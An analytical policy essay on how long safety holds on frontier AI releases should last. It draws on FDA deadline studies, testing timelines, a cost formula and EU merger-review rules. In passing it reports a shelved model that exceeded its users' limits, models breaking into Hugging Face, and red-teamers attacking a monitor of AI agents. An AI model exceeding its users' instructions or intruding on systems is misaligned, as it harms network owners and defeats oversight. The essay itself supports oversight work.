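A reviewer can approve a drug on the last day without having rushed. Suppose she has ten files and six months. She approves the four simplest drugs by the end of month three and spends the remaining time on the difficult ones. The drugs she approves in month six will probably have more safety problems than the early ones even if she never hurries, because they were riskier from the start. Some files might also have sat untouched without a deadline, and finishing those sooner does no harm.

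The *JAMA* study suggests that reviewers do clear easy cases first. Products the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later safety problems. But approvals near the deadline had a higher rate in the same analysis, which adjusted for review time and several other characteristics. Harder cases and haste may both have contributed to the higher rate.

Carpenter and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the deadline from that of a difficult file by comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992. Difficult files took a long time in both periods, but only the later reviewers had a deadline to meet. The drugs approved just before the deadline still had more problems. This comparison is imperfect because the two groups come from different decades, and doctors and regulators have become better at detecting side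 effects.

Researchers can also test the idea by comparing drugs due for a decision in December with drugs approved in December. Companies might time their weakest applications for a December review, hoping that reviewers will be less strict. Cohen and colleagues used the application dates of 1,890 drugs to work out when each decision was due. Drugs that the FDA approved in December had more reported side effects than other drugs, but drugs due for a decision that month did not.

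The agencies also did not appear to save their hardest cases for the end of the year. Drugs approved in December were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target than other drugs, and they had not spent unusually long under review. These checks make haste a more likely explanation but don't prove it, because an application can be difficult in ways that no database records, and deadlines were not assigned to drugs at random.

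Haste can also cause harm and still be worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. This estimate assumes that the drugs caused the deaths reported to regulators, which is often uncertain. It also leaves out the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. If drug agencies are generally too cautious, a looser review might save lives on balance, but it would make little sense to loosen it only for drugs that come up for approval before Christmas.

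They propose a "holding tank", in which drugs approved during a busy period would get a second look before going on sale. For example, a drug approved in December would have to pass a final check in early January. A safety committee could do something similar by asking someone who had not worked to the deadline to reread any decision it made on the last day.

### Shorter tests before a launch

A reviewer's deadline comes from a rule, so researchers can look it up and count the days. Launch dates are harder to study because developers often keep them secret until just before launch and seldom publish how long each test took.

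The *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its models for danger (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, released in 2023, but had only days to evaluate the new o3 model (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One tester called the shorter schedule "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). The *Financial Times*'s sources said the company wanted to keep pace with Google, Meta and xAI.

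All of these accounts come from one newspaper's anonymous sources. The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the change, because a company can automate tests it once ran by hand and learns from each model what to look for in the next. But the sources also said that the testing had become less thorough and that the company was devoting fewer resources to it, which automation alone would not explain.

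By 2026, policy proposals had begun to address the time allowed for testing. Anthropic's framework, for example, included a rule against rushing an outside evaluator. Developers still wanted government reviews to be short, and the industry reportedly sought a 14-day review in the June executive order. This preference suggests that a few weeks matter a great deal to companies, but it doesn't prove that they cut their own tests, since they could test a model for months before handing it over.

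### How much a month costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026 its researcher Jaeho Lee examined how long each model had held the highest score. GPT-4 led for about a year. After another model overtook it in early 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest lead since GPT-4's was just over three months.

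Suppose the model in the invented case would have held the lead for seven weeks, from 16 March until a rival's launch on 4 May. The hold delays its release until 8 April, so the company loses 23 of those 49 days. If the committee had waited until the morning of the launch to impose its 30-day hold, the company would have lost 30 days and had 19 left. Half of the leads were shorter than seven weeks, so some models would have lost the lead before they went on sale.

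For a sales team, that is a strong argument against a hold. But it may overstate the financial loss, because not every customer chooses the model with the highest score on an index. A business that has built its software around one company's models is unlikely to switch each time a rival moves slightly ahead. The seven-week figure also counts models rather than companies, so when a company replaces its own leading model, one stay at the top ends and another begins, but the company loses nothing. And if the law applied the same rules to every developer, a committee might delay the rival's model too.

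A hold hurts a developer most when a competitor is about to launch and faces no hold of its own. Managers will then be most tempted to dispute the committee's concerns, and the committee will find it hardest to resist the pressure.

### Developers that delay their own models

Developers sometimes hold back a model without a government order. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits its users set, a month after slowing work on the original Astra. Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos that April.

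These decisions suggest that competition does not always decide the launch date. OpenAI attributed the August delay to its own framework for dangerous capabilities. If that is the full explanation, a company can follow a rule it wrote in advance despite pressure to launch, even when it is free to change the rule.

But the reasons for these delays were unusually strong. A model that exceeds its users' instructions is dangerous, and customers would soon complain about it, so shelving it also served the company's commercial interests. In the invented case, by contrast, the possible victims are the owners of computer networks that an amateur might attack. Most of them are not the company's customers, and the model's buyers might be happy with it.

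OpenAI's two delays came shortly after its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, when the company was under close public attention and another accident would have been especially damaging. It might act differently with less attention on it and a rival a week from launch.

The public record is also more likely to include safety delays than shortened tests. Companies have good reason to announce that they postponed a model for safety but little reason to announce that they cut a test short, so shortened tests become known only if an employee talks to a reporter. Counting the known cases of each would therefore make developers look more patient than they are.

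### What drug reviews can show about AI releases

The drug studies make it plausible that a deadline would affect a safety committee's judgment. FDA reviewers seem to have hurried even though missing a deadline did not put a drug on the market. Officials in several countries sped up before holidays, though no rule required it. A committee whose members know that the company has booked a launch event for 8 April may hurry in the same way, whatever its formal powers.

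The FDA numbers should not be applied directly to holds on AI models. The FDA's deadlines allowed six to 12 months, and its reviewers could draw on decades of similar cases. A 30-day hold gives a committee far less time with a much less familiar product, which could make the effect of the deadline larger. But the committee may have only one question to answer, and if the team finds the fault in the second test within a week, the committee could answer it without rushing.

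The two systems also differ in what a reviewer has to do at the deadline. A drug can't go on the market until the FDA approves it, so a rushed reviewer can approve a drug that should have been rejected. The agency can also meet its deadline by turning the application down, which hands the work back to the company. The invented company's committee can't refuse the release, and the model may go on sale even if the committee decides nothing. Under that rule, lack of time would lead to fewer bad approvals and more holds that expire without a decision. The drug studies have no data on such cases. They also leave out rejected drugs, so they can't show whether hurried reviewers turned down good ones.

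Above all, these studies cover pressure from review deadlines but not from a company's launch date. FDA reviewers don't work for the company whose drug they are judging or lose a bonus if the drug reaches the market late. Members of an AI company's internal safety committee may have colleagues who depend on the launch, and sometimes money at stake in it. Even with unlimited time, such a committee could still be under pressure to finish by the launch date.

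Researchers are unlikely to produce a study of AI releases as detailed as the drug studies soon. Carpenter and colleagues needed 337 drugs and years of records to reach even an imprecise estimate. Far fewer frontier models come out each year, and a developer may withdraw one long before anyone can trace an injury to it. Bunching would be easier to detect. A regulator could require each developer to record its planned launch date, the date the committee received the final test results and the date of the committee's decision. A few years of those records might reveal whether committees tend to decide just before a launch, although they could not show whether the late decisions were worse.

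## How long a hold should last

Before a safety committee can clear a model with a worrying test result, someone has to reproduce the result, let outsiders test the model, fix the problems they find, and test again. Reports from evaluators in 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of how long this takes. Whether a hold should last that long depends on how large the danger is and how much is lost by waiting, and a short formula can be used to compare the two.

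### The work a hold has to make room for

In the invented case, the team might need a few days to run the hacking test a third time and settle which of the two scores to believe. If the higher score was right, the team has to add a safeguard and check that it works. Patricia Paskov, who directs standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described this cycle of tests, fixes and more tests in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A hold with time for only one round of tests could end before the team has tested its fix for a known fault.

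Outside testing usually takes longest. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should have independent evaluators assess each model for systemic risk. There are exceptions for a model already proven comparably safe and for a developer that can't find evaluators after a reasonable effort, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is four working weeks, so a 30-day hold would leave less than a week to fix any problems and retest the model.

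### How long outside testers have had

In practice, testers get less time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed, though many developers disclose none. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors.

| Model | Outside tester | Time before release |
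|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
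| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

None of these tests lasted 20 business days. The figures show how much time developers gave testers, who may have needed much more.

Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones, or rerun tests that failed, and the hypothetical committee needs a rerun.

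The developer's own staff can run short of time too. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, its report on the model's tests, says employees used the model "under time pressure" to debug the software used to test it. It warns that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Opus 4.6 had also become too capable for the company's hacking tests to track its progress. A committee worried about such a model's hacking skills might have to wait for someone to build a harder test.

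Some checks finish only after the launch. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6 on 12 March, five weeks after the model's release, and found the evidence in the report generally clear. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was more critical and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The weaknesses in Anthropic's argument don't prove that the model was dangerous, but a committee would have wanted to know about them before the launch.

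More access can partly compensate for having less time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two cases in which evaluators worked inside a developer's offices. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

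Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because models change too fast for occasional visits. Evaluators already inside the developer could start work on the first day of a hold, but the committee would still need the hold to keep the model off the market until that work was finished.

Outside testers can also lose access altogether. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share several new models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute had already gone without early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, though it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that Anthropic had used the institute's earlier findings to improve its defences.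 Since a hold doesn't by itself give testers access, the rules have to guarantee that as well.

### A formula for the length

Let *p* be the chance that the model has a serious fault, and *H* the harm in dollars that the fault would cause after release. Each day of delay costs *c*. If there is a fault, testers need *T* days on average to find it.

Suppose that testers are equally likely to find a hidden fault on any day of the search. The chance that they have found it by day *t* is then 1 − exp(−*t*/*T*), which is about 63% after *T* days and 86% after twice as long. The expected cost of a hold of *t* days is the harm from a fault they miss plus the cost of the delay:

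*pH* × exp(−*t*/*T*) + *ct*

Another day is worth waiting for if it prevents more expected harm than it costs. The harm prevented per day is (*pH*/*T*) × exp(−*t*/*T*), which shrinks as the search goes on, because testers have probably found the fault already if there is one. The hold should end when this amount has fallen to *c*, which happens at

*t* = *T* × ln(*pH*/(*cT*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *pH* is no greater than *cT*, even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best length is zero.

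Take a delay that costs $20 million a day, and a one-in-ten chance of a fault that would do $10 billion of damage, so that *pH* is $1 billion. If testers need ten days on average, *cT* is $200 million. The ratio is five, its logarithm is about 1.6, and the best hold lasts about 16 days. The other rows change the harm, the speed of testing, or both:

| Expected harm (*pH*) | Average days to find a fault (*T*) | Best length of hold | Chance of missing the fault |
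|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 | 16 days | 20% |
| $10 billion | 10 | 39 days | 2% |
| $10 billion | 30 | 84 days | 6% |
| $1 billion | 30 | 15 days | 60% |

Raising the expected harm tenfold adds only 23 days to the best hold, because each extra day adds less to the chance of finding the fault. Slow testing more than doubles the best length when the expected harm is $10 billion, but slightly shortens it at $1 billion, because a long search is no longer worth its cost. Even with the best hold, testers may miss the fault, and in the last row they probably will.

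Faster testing helps more than debating how many days a hold should last. At $10 billion of expected harm, cutting *T* from 30 days to 10 reduces the combined cost of delay and missed faults from about $2.3 billion to $1 billion. That is a good reason to hire testers and arrange their access in advance.

### What people disagree about when they ask for 14, 30 or 90 days

The industry's 14 days, the June executive order's 30 and the abandoned draft's 90 were periods of government access, but they are also natural candidates for the length of a hold. With the cost of delay still at $20 million a day, the formula can run backwards to find the expected harm at which each would be the best choice:

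| Length | Expected harm if *T* is 10 days | Expected harm if *T* is 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $0.8 billion | $1 billion |
| 30 days | $4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 90 days | $1.6 trillion | $12 billion |

Someone who wants a 90-day hold and thinks testing is quick must expect an enormous disaster. If testing is slow, an expected harm of only $12 billion is enough to justify the same hold. Two people who agree about the danger can still want holds of different lengths if they disagree about the cost of delay. Only the ratio of expected harm (*pH*) to daily cost (*c*) matters, so halving *c* has the same effect as doubling *pH*.

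*T* is the easiest of these quantities to measure. A regulator could record when testers started looking for each fault and when they found it, though faults that nobody found would be missing from the average. *H* is the hardest to measure because the worst accidents have not happened yet.

Testers' reports suggest that 14 days is enough to rerun an existing test and not much else. Thirty days seems reasonable for a hold over one specific result, if the testers already have access. A danger that needs a new kind of test could easily justify a longer hold, but a 90-day hold on every release would be hard to defend without evidence that testing takes that long.

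### Where the formula can go wrong

Testers may find nothing in the first days because they are still getting access or building their tests. If this set-up takes a fixed number of days, the formula still gives the right length for the search that follows, and the set-up time is added to it. In the first example, ten days of set-up would lengthen the hold from 16 days to 26. With more than about 24 days of set-up, the hold as a whole would do more harm than good, and the committee would be better off not starting it.

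Faults also differ in how hard they are to find, which an average *T* can hide. Suppose that half of the $1 billion in expected harm comes from faults that take three days on average to find, and half from faults that take 60. The best hold would then be only about eight days, and nearly nine in ten of the hard-to-find faults would still be undetected when it ended.

Some faults may not show up in any test before release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results mean much outside the settings tested. In November 2026 Anthropic published a paper arguing that single-question tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. If tests could find only half of the serious faults, the best hold in the first example would fall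 from 16 days to nine, and better tests would do more good than extra days.

The same correction applies if the company might ignore what the testers find, because a hold prevents harm only if somebody acts on the findings. A committee whose warnings change the launch half the time should also count only half of *pH*.

For the very worst dangers, *p* and *H* are close to guesses. Few people could say whether the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is one in 1,000, which makes the expected harm $10 billion, or one in 10,000, which makes it $1 billion. With quick testing, the best hold is 39 days in the first case and 16 in the second, so a tenfold error doesn't make the formula useless. But the formula counts only expected harm and gives no extra weight to an accident that nobody could recover from. Anyone who thinks such accidents deserve special caution will want a longer hold, or a veto.

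The right length also depends on whose losses are counted. When a sale goes to a rival, the developer loses the whole sale, but the public loses only the difference between the two products. The developer may also have to pay for only a small part of any disaster. If it expected to bear a tenth of the harm in the first example, its own *pH* would be $100 million, less than the *cT* of $200 million, and it would prefer no hold. Managers can reach that conclusion honestly, so the length should not be left to them.

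### Delays that developers can plan for

A day of delay does much less harm if everybody knows about it in advance. A developer that must always wait 30 days can use the time to write documentation, train its sales staff, prepare its computers and start on the next model. After the first delayed launch, new models can come out as often as before, though each will be a month older at launch than it would have been without the hold. If rivals face the same wait, no developer falls behind the others because of it.

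An exceptional hold comes after the company has made its plans. It may have rented computers that now sit idle and promised the model to customers, while a rival with no hold goes ahead. The delay can be expensive because the median model leads for only about seven weeks.

Suppose a day of planned delay costs $5 million instead of $20 million. The danger that justified a 16-day hold in the first example would then justify 30 days. But a planned delay applies to every model, including the many that nobody has reason to worry about. If an ordinary model has a one in 100 chance of a serious fault, instead of one in ten, the best planned delay is about a week. The figures are invented, but they support a short review of every model before launch, followed by a longer hold for the few that look dangerous.

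### Whether waiting makes developers rush earlier

A mandatory delay might also change when developers finish their models. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models release as a race between two firms. The paper is a preprint labelled preliminary and has not been peer reviewed. In the model, each firm's product gets better and safer with time, though the gains shrink. The firm that releases first takes more than half of the market. Each firm therefore releases sooner than it would without a rival, and sooner than would be best for society.

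Qi then adds a compulsory wait between the announcement that a model is ready and its release, and assumes that the firm can't improve the model while it waits. Qi concludes that firms will announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait. If a firm would have released on day 100, a 30-day wait would make it announce on day 70 and still launch on day 100. The model would have had 30 fewer days of work, so the delay would make the public less safe.

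That conclusion doesn't follow from the paper's own equations. A common wait delays all sales by 30 days, which reduces the value of every possible announcement date by the same proportion, so the ranking of the dates doesn't change. The paper's appendix shows that the firms face the same problem as before, which means they should still announce on day 100. They would then launch on day 130, with an AI model no worse than without the rule.

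The rush could still happen for a reason outside the model. For example, a promise to customers or a foreign rival that doesn't have to wait might fix the launch date, and the developer could then meet it only by submitting earlier. With a 30-day wait, a company launching on 16 March would have to submit its AI model by 14 February, even if the model wasn't finished.

Qi accepts that a delay backfires only if three conditions hold together: firms can't improve the model during the wait, competition is intense, and the advantage of being first comes from the announcement instead of the release. Competition among AI developers is clearly intense, but the other two conditions depend largely on the rules. A safety hold should let the developer repair the model, since repair is one of its purposes. The released version may then differ from the tested one, a problem Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues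 also see in long evaluations. A cautious way to deal with this is to test several versions and count the highest score any of them reaches, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6, but testers would still have to check the final repair.

The model also assumes that a better product is always a safer one, which fits AI badly. Improving an AI system that makes careless mistakes may make it safer, but a system that is better at breaking into networks is more dangerous, and another month of training could make it more dangerous still.

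Qi prefers a minimum safety standard to a delay, because a developer can't meet a standard by submitting early. A hold that ends as soon as the developer answers the committee's question works partly like a standard. It keeps the developer focused on the fault, and only a developer that fails to answer has to wait until the last day.

### What delay costs the public

Critics of pre-release review worry more about the people who go without the product than about the developer's lost sales. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. It cites unnamed experts who estimate that this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year. Few people blamed the FDA for those deaths, which the article calls an "invisible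 graveyard". Holding back an AI model could similarly delay medical diagnoses, new drugs and repairs to insecure software.

These losses are real and should be included in *c*. If each day of delay cost society $100 million instead of $20 million, the best hold in the first example would be zero. With an expected harm of $10 billion, the same increase would shorten the best hold from 39 days to 23. Including these losses therefore favors shorter and fewer holds, but a hold can still be justified when the expected harm is large.

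The comparison with drugs also makes a short hold seem more harmful than it is. Patients waited years for propranolol. AI models last 10 to 15 months by the article's estimate, so a 30-day hold would take up roughly 7% to 10% of a model's life. A 90-day hold would take up 20% to 30%, which is much harder to justify. People can also keep using the previous model during a hold, so they lose only the improvement. That loss could still be serious if the new model finds security flaws that the old one misses.

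Out of Control adds that delay favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a postponed launch. A startup with one product and a few months of money might not. Limiting holds to frontier models protects most small companies, because few can afford the computing power to train one. It doesn't protect a small firm that has built its business on another company's held model, or a new developer that has just reached the frontier. Exempting small developers would be risky, since a model's danger doesn't depend on the size of its maker. Giving them free access to government testers would be a safer way to help.

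In Qi's model, firms release earlier and less safely when more of them compete, which complicates this argument. If delay drove some developers out, the rest might hurry less. That would be a poor reason to adopt a rule that harms small firms, because the paper has other problems and it is dangerous to leave a powerful technology to two or three companies.

Defenders of review answer that other industries already accept this burden. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) gives FDA drug testing as an example and argues that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight. This is a good argument for letting reviewers stop a release, but it gives little help in deciding how long a hold should last, since reviewers could have that power for ten days or a hundred.

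### Starting the clock with a complete notice

Starting the clock only with a complete notice protects testing time. If a 16-day hold starts before the testers have access to the model and they lose the first ten days, the formula gives them a 45% chance of finding the fault in the first example, down from 80%.

The notice needs to contain what testers use. The most basic level of access that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues recommend includes a version of the model trained without refusals, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, and the ability to switch off its input and output filters. Without these, a tester may not be able to tell whether a model can't do something dangerous or merely declines to.

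Starting the clock only when the notice is complete doesn't remove the pressure of a launch date. Employees may hurry to finish the notice and could run the last tests carelessly. But the committee can catch some of that carelessness because it still has its full review period. If the clock started earlier, the committee would lose review days while waiting for the rest of the notice, and it couldn't recover them.

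### Keeping the launch date private

A developer can also put pressure on the committee by announcing a release date. Once the public expects the model on 16 March, a delay disappoints customers and embarrasses the company, so each day of the hold costs more. If the announcement raises the daily cost from $5 million to $20 million, the best hold in the first example shrinks from 30 days to 16, even though the model is no safer.

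A rule against announcing a launch date until the review or hold is over would prevent this. It would also weaken Qi's third condition, since a developer could gain less by announcing first. The developer could still tell its staff and suppliers when it hoped to launch, and tell customers that a new model was under review.

Such a rule would be hard to enforce against leaks, and a court might strike it down as a restriction on speech if a government imposed it. A company could adopt it for its own committee without that legal risk. The rule also conflicts with publishing a hold's end date, which gives outside researchers time to raise a concern. Anyone who knows that a hold ends on 8 April will guess that the launch is planned for 9 April. A required gap of about a week between the end of the hold and the launch would make that guess less reliable and give the company time to send its invitations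 after the committee had finished.

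## Extensions, stopped clocks and refiling

A 30-day limit on a hold protects the developer only if reviewers can't easily extend it, and it protects the public only if the developer can't let the 30 days run out before giving reviewers the information they need. In merger and foreign-investment reviews, second requests, timing agreements and refiling can add months to the statutory periods, so the rules for extending a hold should be set as carefully as its length.

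### Six ways to lengthen a fixed period

| Method | Example | Who controls it | How someone can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extension of set length | CFIUS's extra 15 days | The reviewer, or whoever must approve the extension | The reviewer treats the extra days as part of the normal period |
| Renewal on new findings | Final orders under the FRONTIER Act | The reviewer | The reviewer reissues old findings with a new date |
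| A clock that restarts when information arrives | Second requests in US mergers | The reviewer decides what to ask for, and the company decides when to answer | The reviewer asks for more than it needs |
| A stopped clock | In-depth merger reviews in the EU | The reviewer stops the clock, and the company restarts it by answering | The reviewer sets a date that the company can't meet, or the company holds back data to gain time |
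| Extension by consent | Timing agreements in US mergers | Both sides | The stronger side makes it too costly to refuse |
| Refiling | Notices to CFIUS | The company, sometimes with the reviewer's permission | Both sides use it to get round a limit on extensions |

A single extension of set length is the easiest to plan around, because a developer can work out the latest possible end date before the hold begins. The other five methods don't allow this unless the rules add a cap.

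Stopping the clock adds less time than restarting it. Suppose the committee in the invented case finds on 29 March, 20 days into its hold, that it lacks a test log, and the log arrives on 8 April. If the clock stops while the committee waits, the committee still has its last ten days and the hold ends on 18 April. If the clock restarts from zero when the log arrives, the hold ends on 8 May. A restart makes sense when the missing document is so important that the work done without it was wasted. Restarting over one log would harm the developer far more than the delay harmed the committee.

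### The deadlines in European merger control

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, reviews large mergers that affect the European market. Companies generally may not complete such a deal until the Commission clears it or the deadline passes without a decision. Deadlines under the merger regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004) are in working days, so 25 days is about five weeks.

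| Stage | Ordinary limit | Limit if the companies offer remedies | Further extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review (Phase I) | 25 working days | 35 working days | None |
| In-depth review (Phase II) | 90 working days | 105 working days, if the offer comes on day 55 or later | Up to 20 working days in total |

*Remedies* are changes to the deal, such as the sale of a factory, that the companies offer to meet the Commission's objections. The first review also gets 35 days if a national competition authority asks to take over the case. In an in-depth review, the companies may request extra time once, within the first 15 working days. The Commission may propose more time at any point, but the companies must agree. An in-depth review can therefore last at most 125 working days, or about six months, unless the clock stops. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, still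 gives these limits for in-depth reviews.

The timing rule for remedies rewards companies that offer them early. Offering remedies on day 40 of an in-depth review doesn't lengthen it, but offering them on day 60 adds 15 days so the Commission can check them. A hold on an AI model could work the same way. A developer that proposed a new safeguard in the first week would face no extra delay, but one that waited until the last few days would face a longer hold so the committee could test it.

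If the Commission hasn't decided by the end of either phase, the regulation treats the deal as cleared. However, the case passes automatically to a national authority that has requested it if the Commission is already conducting an in-depth review and, despite a reminder, neither answers the request nor prepares to act itself within 65 working days of the notification.

### How often the Commission stops the clock

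The Commission may stop the clock if a company's conduct, such as missing the deadline in an ordinary information request, has forced the Commission to demand information by formal decision or to order an inspection. The regulation describes stopping the clock as exceptional, but it has become normal in recent in-depth reviews. The figures to 2019 come from *Analysing EC Merger Decisions* (2021), and those for 2024 and 2025 come from the yearly counts in Dechert's *DAMITT 2024 Annual Report* (2025) and its successor.

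| Period | In-depth reviews in which the Commission stopped the clock |
|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | 17% |
| 2010–2014 | 50% |
| 2015–2019 | 60% |
| 2024 | 80% (four of five) |
| 2025 | 100% (two of two) |

The last two rows cover only seven reviews, so the exact percentages mean little. But *Fast or slow lane?*, by another law firm, A&O Shearman, also counted reviews that were still open and found that the Commission had stopped the clock in every in-depth review it opened or concluded in 2025.

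In 2024 the stops added an average of 65 working days, or 13 weeks, which is more than half of the 125-day maximum. The Commission can stop the clock more than once in the same case. In the 2010s it averaged about 1.5 stops per affected case, and the law firm WSGR noted several investigations in 2017 with more than one. The longest stops lasted most of a year. Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2021* (2021) records 216 working days in the review of Fincantieri's later abandoned bid for the French shipyard Chantiers de l'Atlantique, and more than 200 in another shipbuilding merger that was then still under review. In China, the regulator stopped the clock for about 17 months in one airline merger, according to A&O Shearman.

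These figures don't show who was to blame. The Commission asks for large volumes of internal documents in an in-depth review, and a reviewer that faces deemed approval has a reason to set dates that companies will miss. Companies can also cause the delay. Ormosi (2009), in *Are all mergers equally delay-averse?*, studied mergers from 1999 to 2008 in which the Commission had intervened. He attributed companies' failure to supply information either to carelessness or to a deliberate effort to stop the clock during the first review, so that they would have time to arrange remedies and avoid an in-depth one.

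Ormosi thinks the deliberate stops may benefit society, since they can settle a case sooner. An AI developer might also welcome a stopped clock if it needed two more weeks to fix a fault. The pause would do the public little harm while the model stayed off the market, but the committee's testers would have to remain available without knowing when their work would resume.

EU law doesn't limit how long the clock can be stopped. Ormosi reports that a few national systems, including those of Denmark, Hungary and Ireland, did have a limit in 2009. A cap protects companies from an endless review, but it also lets a company with something to hide wait out the stop. The developer of a held model, for example, could stay silent for 15 days if it knew the clock would then restart whether or not it answered.

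### Extra time that no clock counts

European reviews also take longer because companies talk to the Commission for months before they file. In the two in-depth reviews that ended in 2025, these talks averaged 8.4 months and the formal review 7.1, according to Dechert. Dechert also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the Commission cleared two deals with remedies on time, in 35 working days each, but about 7.8 months had passed since the companies announced them. Some of that time went on the companies' own preparations, and other approvals can also delay a filing.

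Most companies don't face delays like these. Nearly 90% of the cases that ended in 2024 went through simplified procedures, and ordinary simplified reviews took an average of 16.8 working days from notification to decision. The long talks occur mostly in difficult cases, which are also the ones a safety committee would hold. A committee that insisted on informal discussions before accepting a developer's notice could add months of delay without using any of its hold period, so the developer needs a right to file when it chooses.

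Refiling is rare in Europe. Dechert counted one case in 2025, as it had in 2024. Companies notified 9,647 mergers to the European Commission between September 1990 and May 2025 and withdrew 257 of them (European Commission, 2025), though the figures don't separate abandoned deals from refiled ones. Refiling may be rare partly because the Commission has other ways to get more time. The regulation also makes refiling difficult once an in-depth review has begun, because the Commission must then end the case with a decision unless the companies prove that they have abandoned the deal. Companies that planned to refile the same deal could hardly prove that. CFIUS, by contrast, often lets companies withdraw and refile at this stage.

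An extension can end a deal without any formal refusal. Merging companies usually agree on a date after which either may withdraw. A&O Shearman reports that in two of the three US mergers abandoned in 2025, the buyer said it was withdrawing because the agency had not finished its review before that date. A rival's launch could similarly lead a developer to abandon the release of a held model.

### New data from a drug applicant

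The FDA can take three more months to review an application to sell a drug if the company submits a *major amendment* in the last three months of the review, such as significant data from a study the agency has not seen before. The federal rule, in eCFR's *Amendments to an unapproved NDA, supplement, or resubmission* (an NDA is a new drug application), treats the submission as the company's agreement to the extension. The agency can extend a review for this reason only once. It can also choose not to extend the review and leave the new data for the next round.

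A major amendment that arrives earlier does not move the deadline. Like the EU's rule on remedies, this rule adds time only if the change comes too late for the reviewer to examine it within the ordinary period.

Under an older, harsher FDA rule, any major amendment immediately restarted the whole 180-day clock, according to the trade publication Citeline. The agency then switched to extensions based on the amount of new work, such as 60 days for a full new analysis of existing studies, with a maximum of 180. The present rule is cruder but more predictable, because a late amendment can extend the review by three months at most.

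The applicant's "agreement" to the extension is partly a fiction, since the applicant agrees simply by sending the data. But holding the data back risks a refusal and a new round of review, so many applicants will prefer the three-month extension. Citeline's *User Fee Extensions Are Key To CDER's First Cycle Review Success* describes major amendments as replacing refusal letters when the FDA has a problem with an application. Both sides can gain from that. If a model may be released once a safety committee's hold runs out, the committee needs extensions much more than the FDA does, because a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

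### A timetable for the invented case

The timetable below is the author's illustration and does not come from any law or proposal. It applies to a company's safety committee and adds an outside panel whose members neither the company nor the committee chooses.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The developer sends a complete notice and gives testers access to the model |
| 5 March | Last day for the committee to say what is missing from the notice |
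| 9 March | The committee imposes a 30-day hold and names the test result and the question behind it |
| 12 March | The committee sends its full written reasons, including the evidence that would settle the question |
| 23 March | The developer's response is due |
| 30 March | The committee's answer is due, in which it either lifts the hold or explains what remains unresolved |
| 1 April | Last day to ask the panel for an extension |
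| 7 April | The panel's decision is due, and silence means no extension |
| 8 April | The hold expires, unless the panel has extended it |
| 29 April | An extended hold expires |

If the developer's response is late, the clock stops on 23 March and restarts when the response arrives, so every later date moves back by the length of the delay. If the committee misses its 30 March deadline, the hold still lasts until 8 April, but the committee can't ask for more time.

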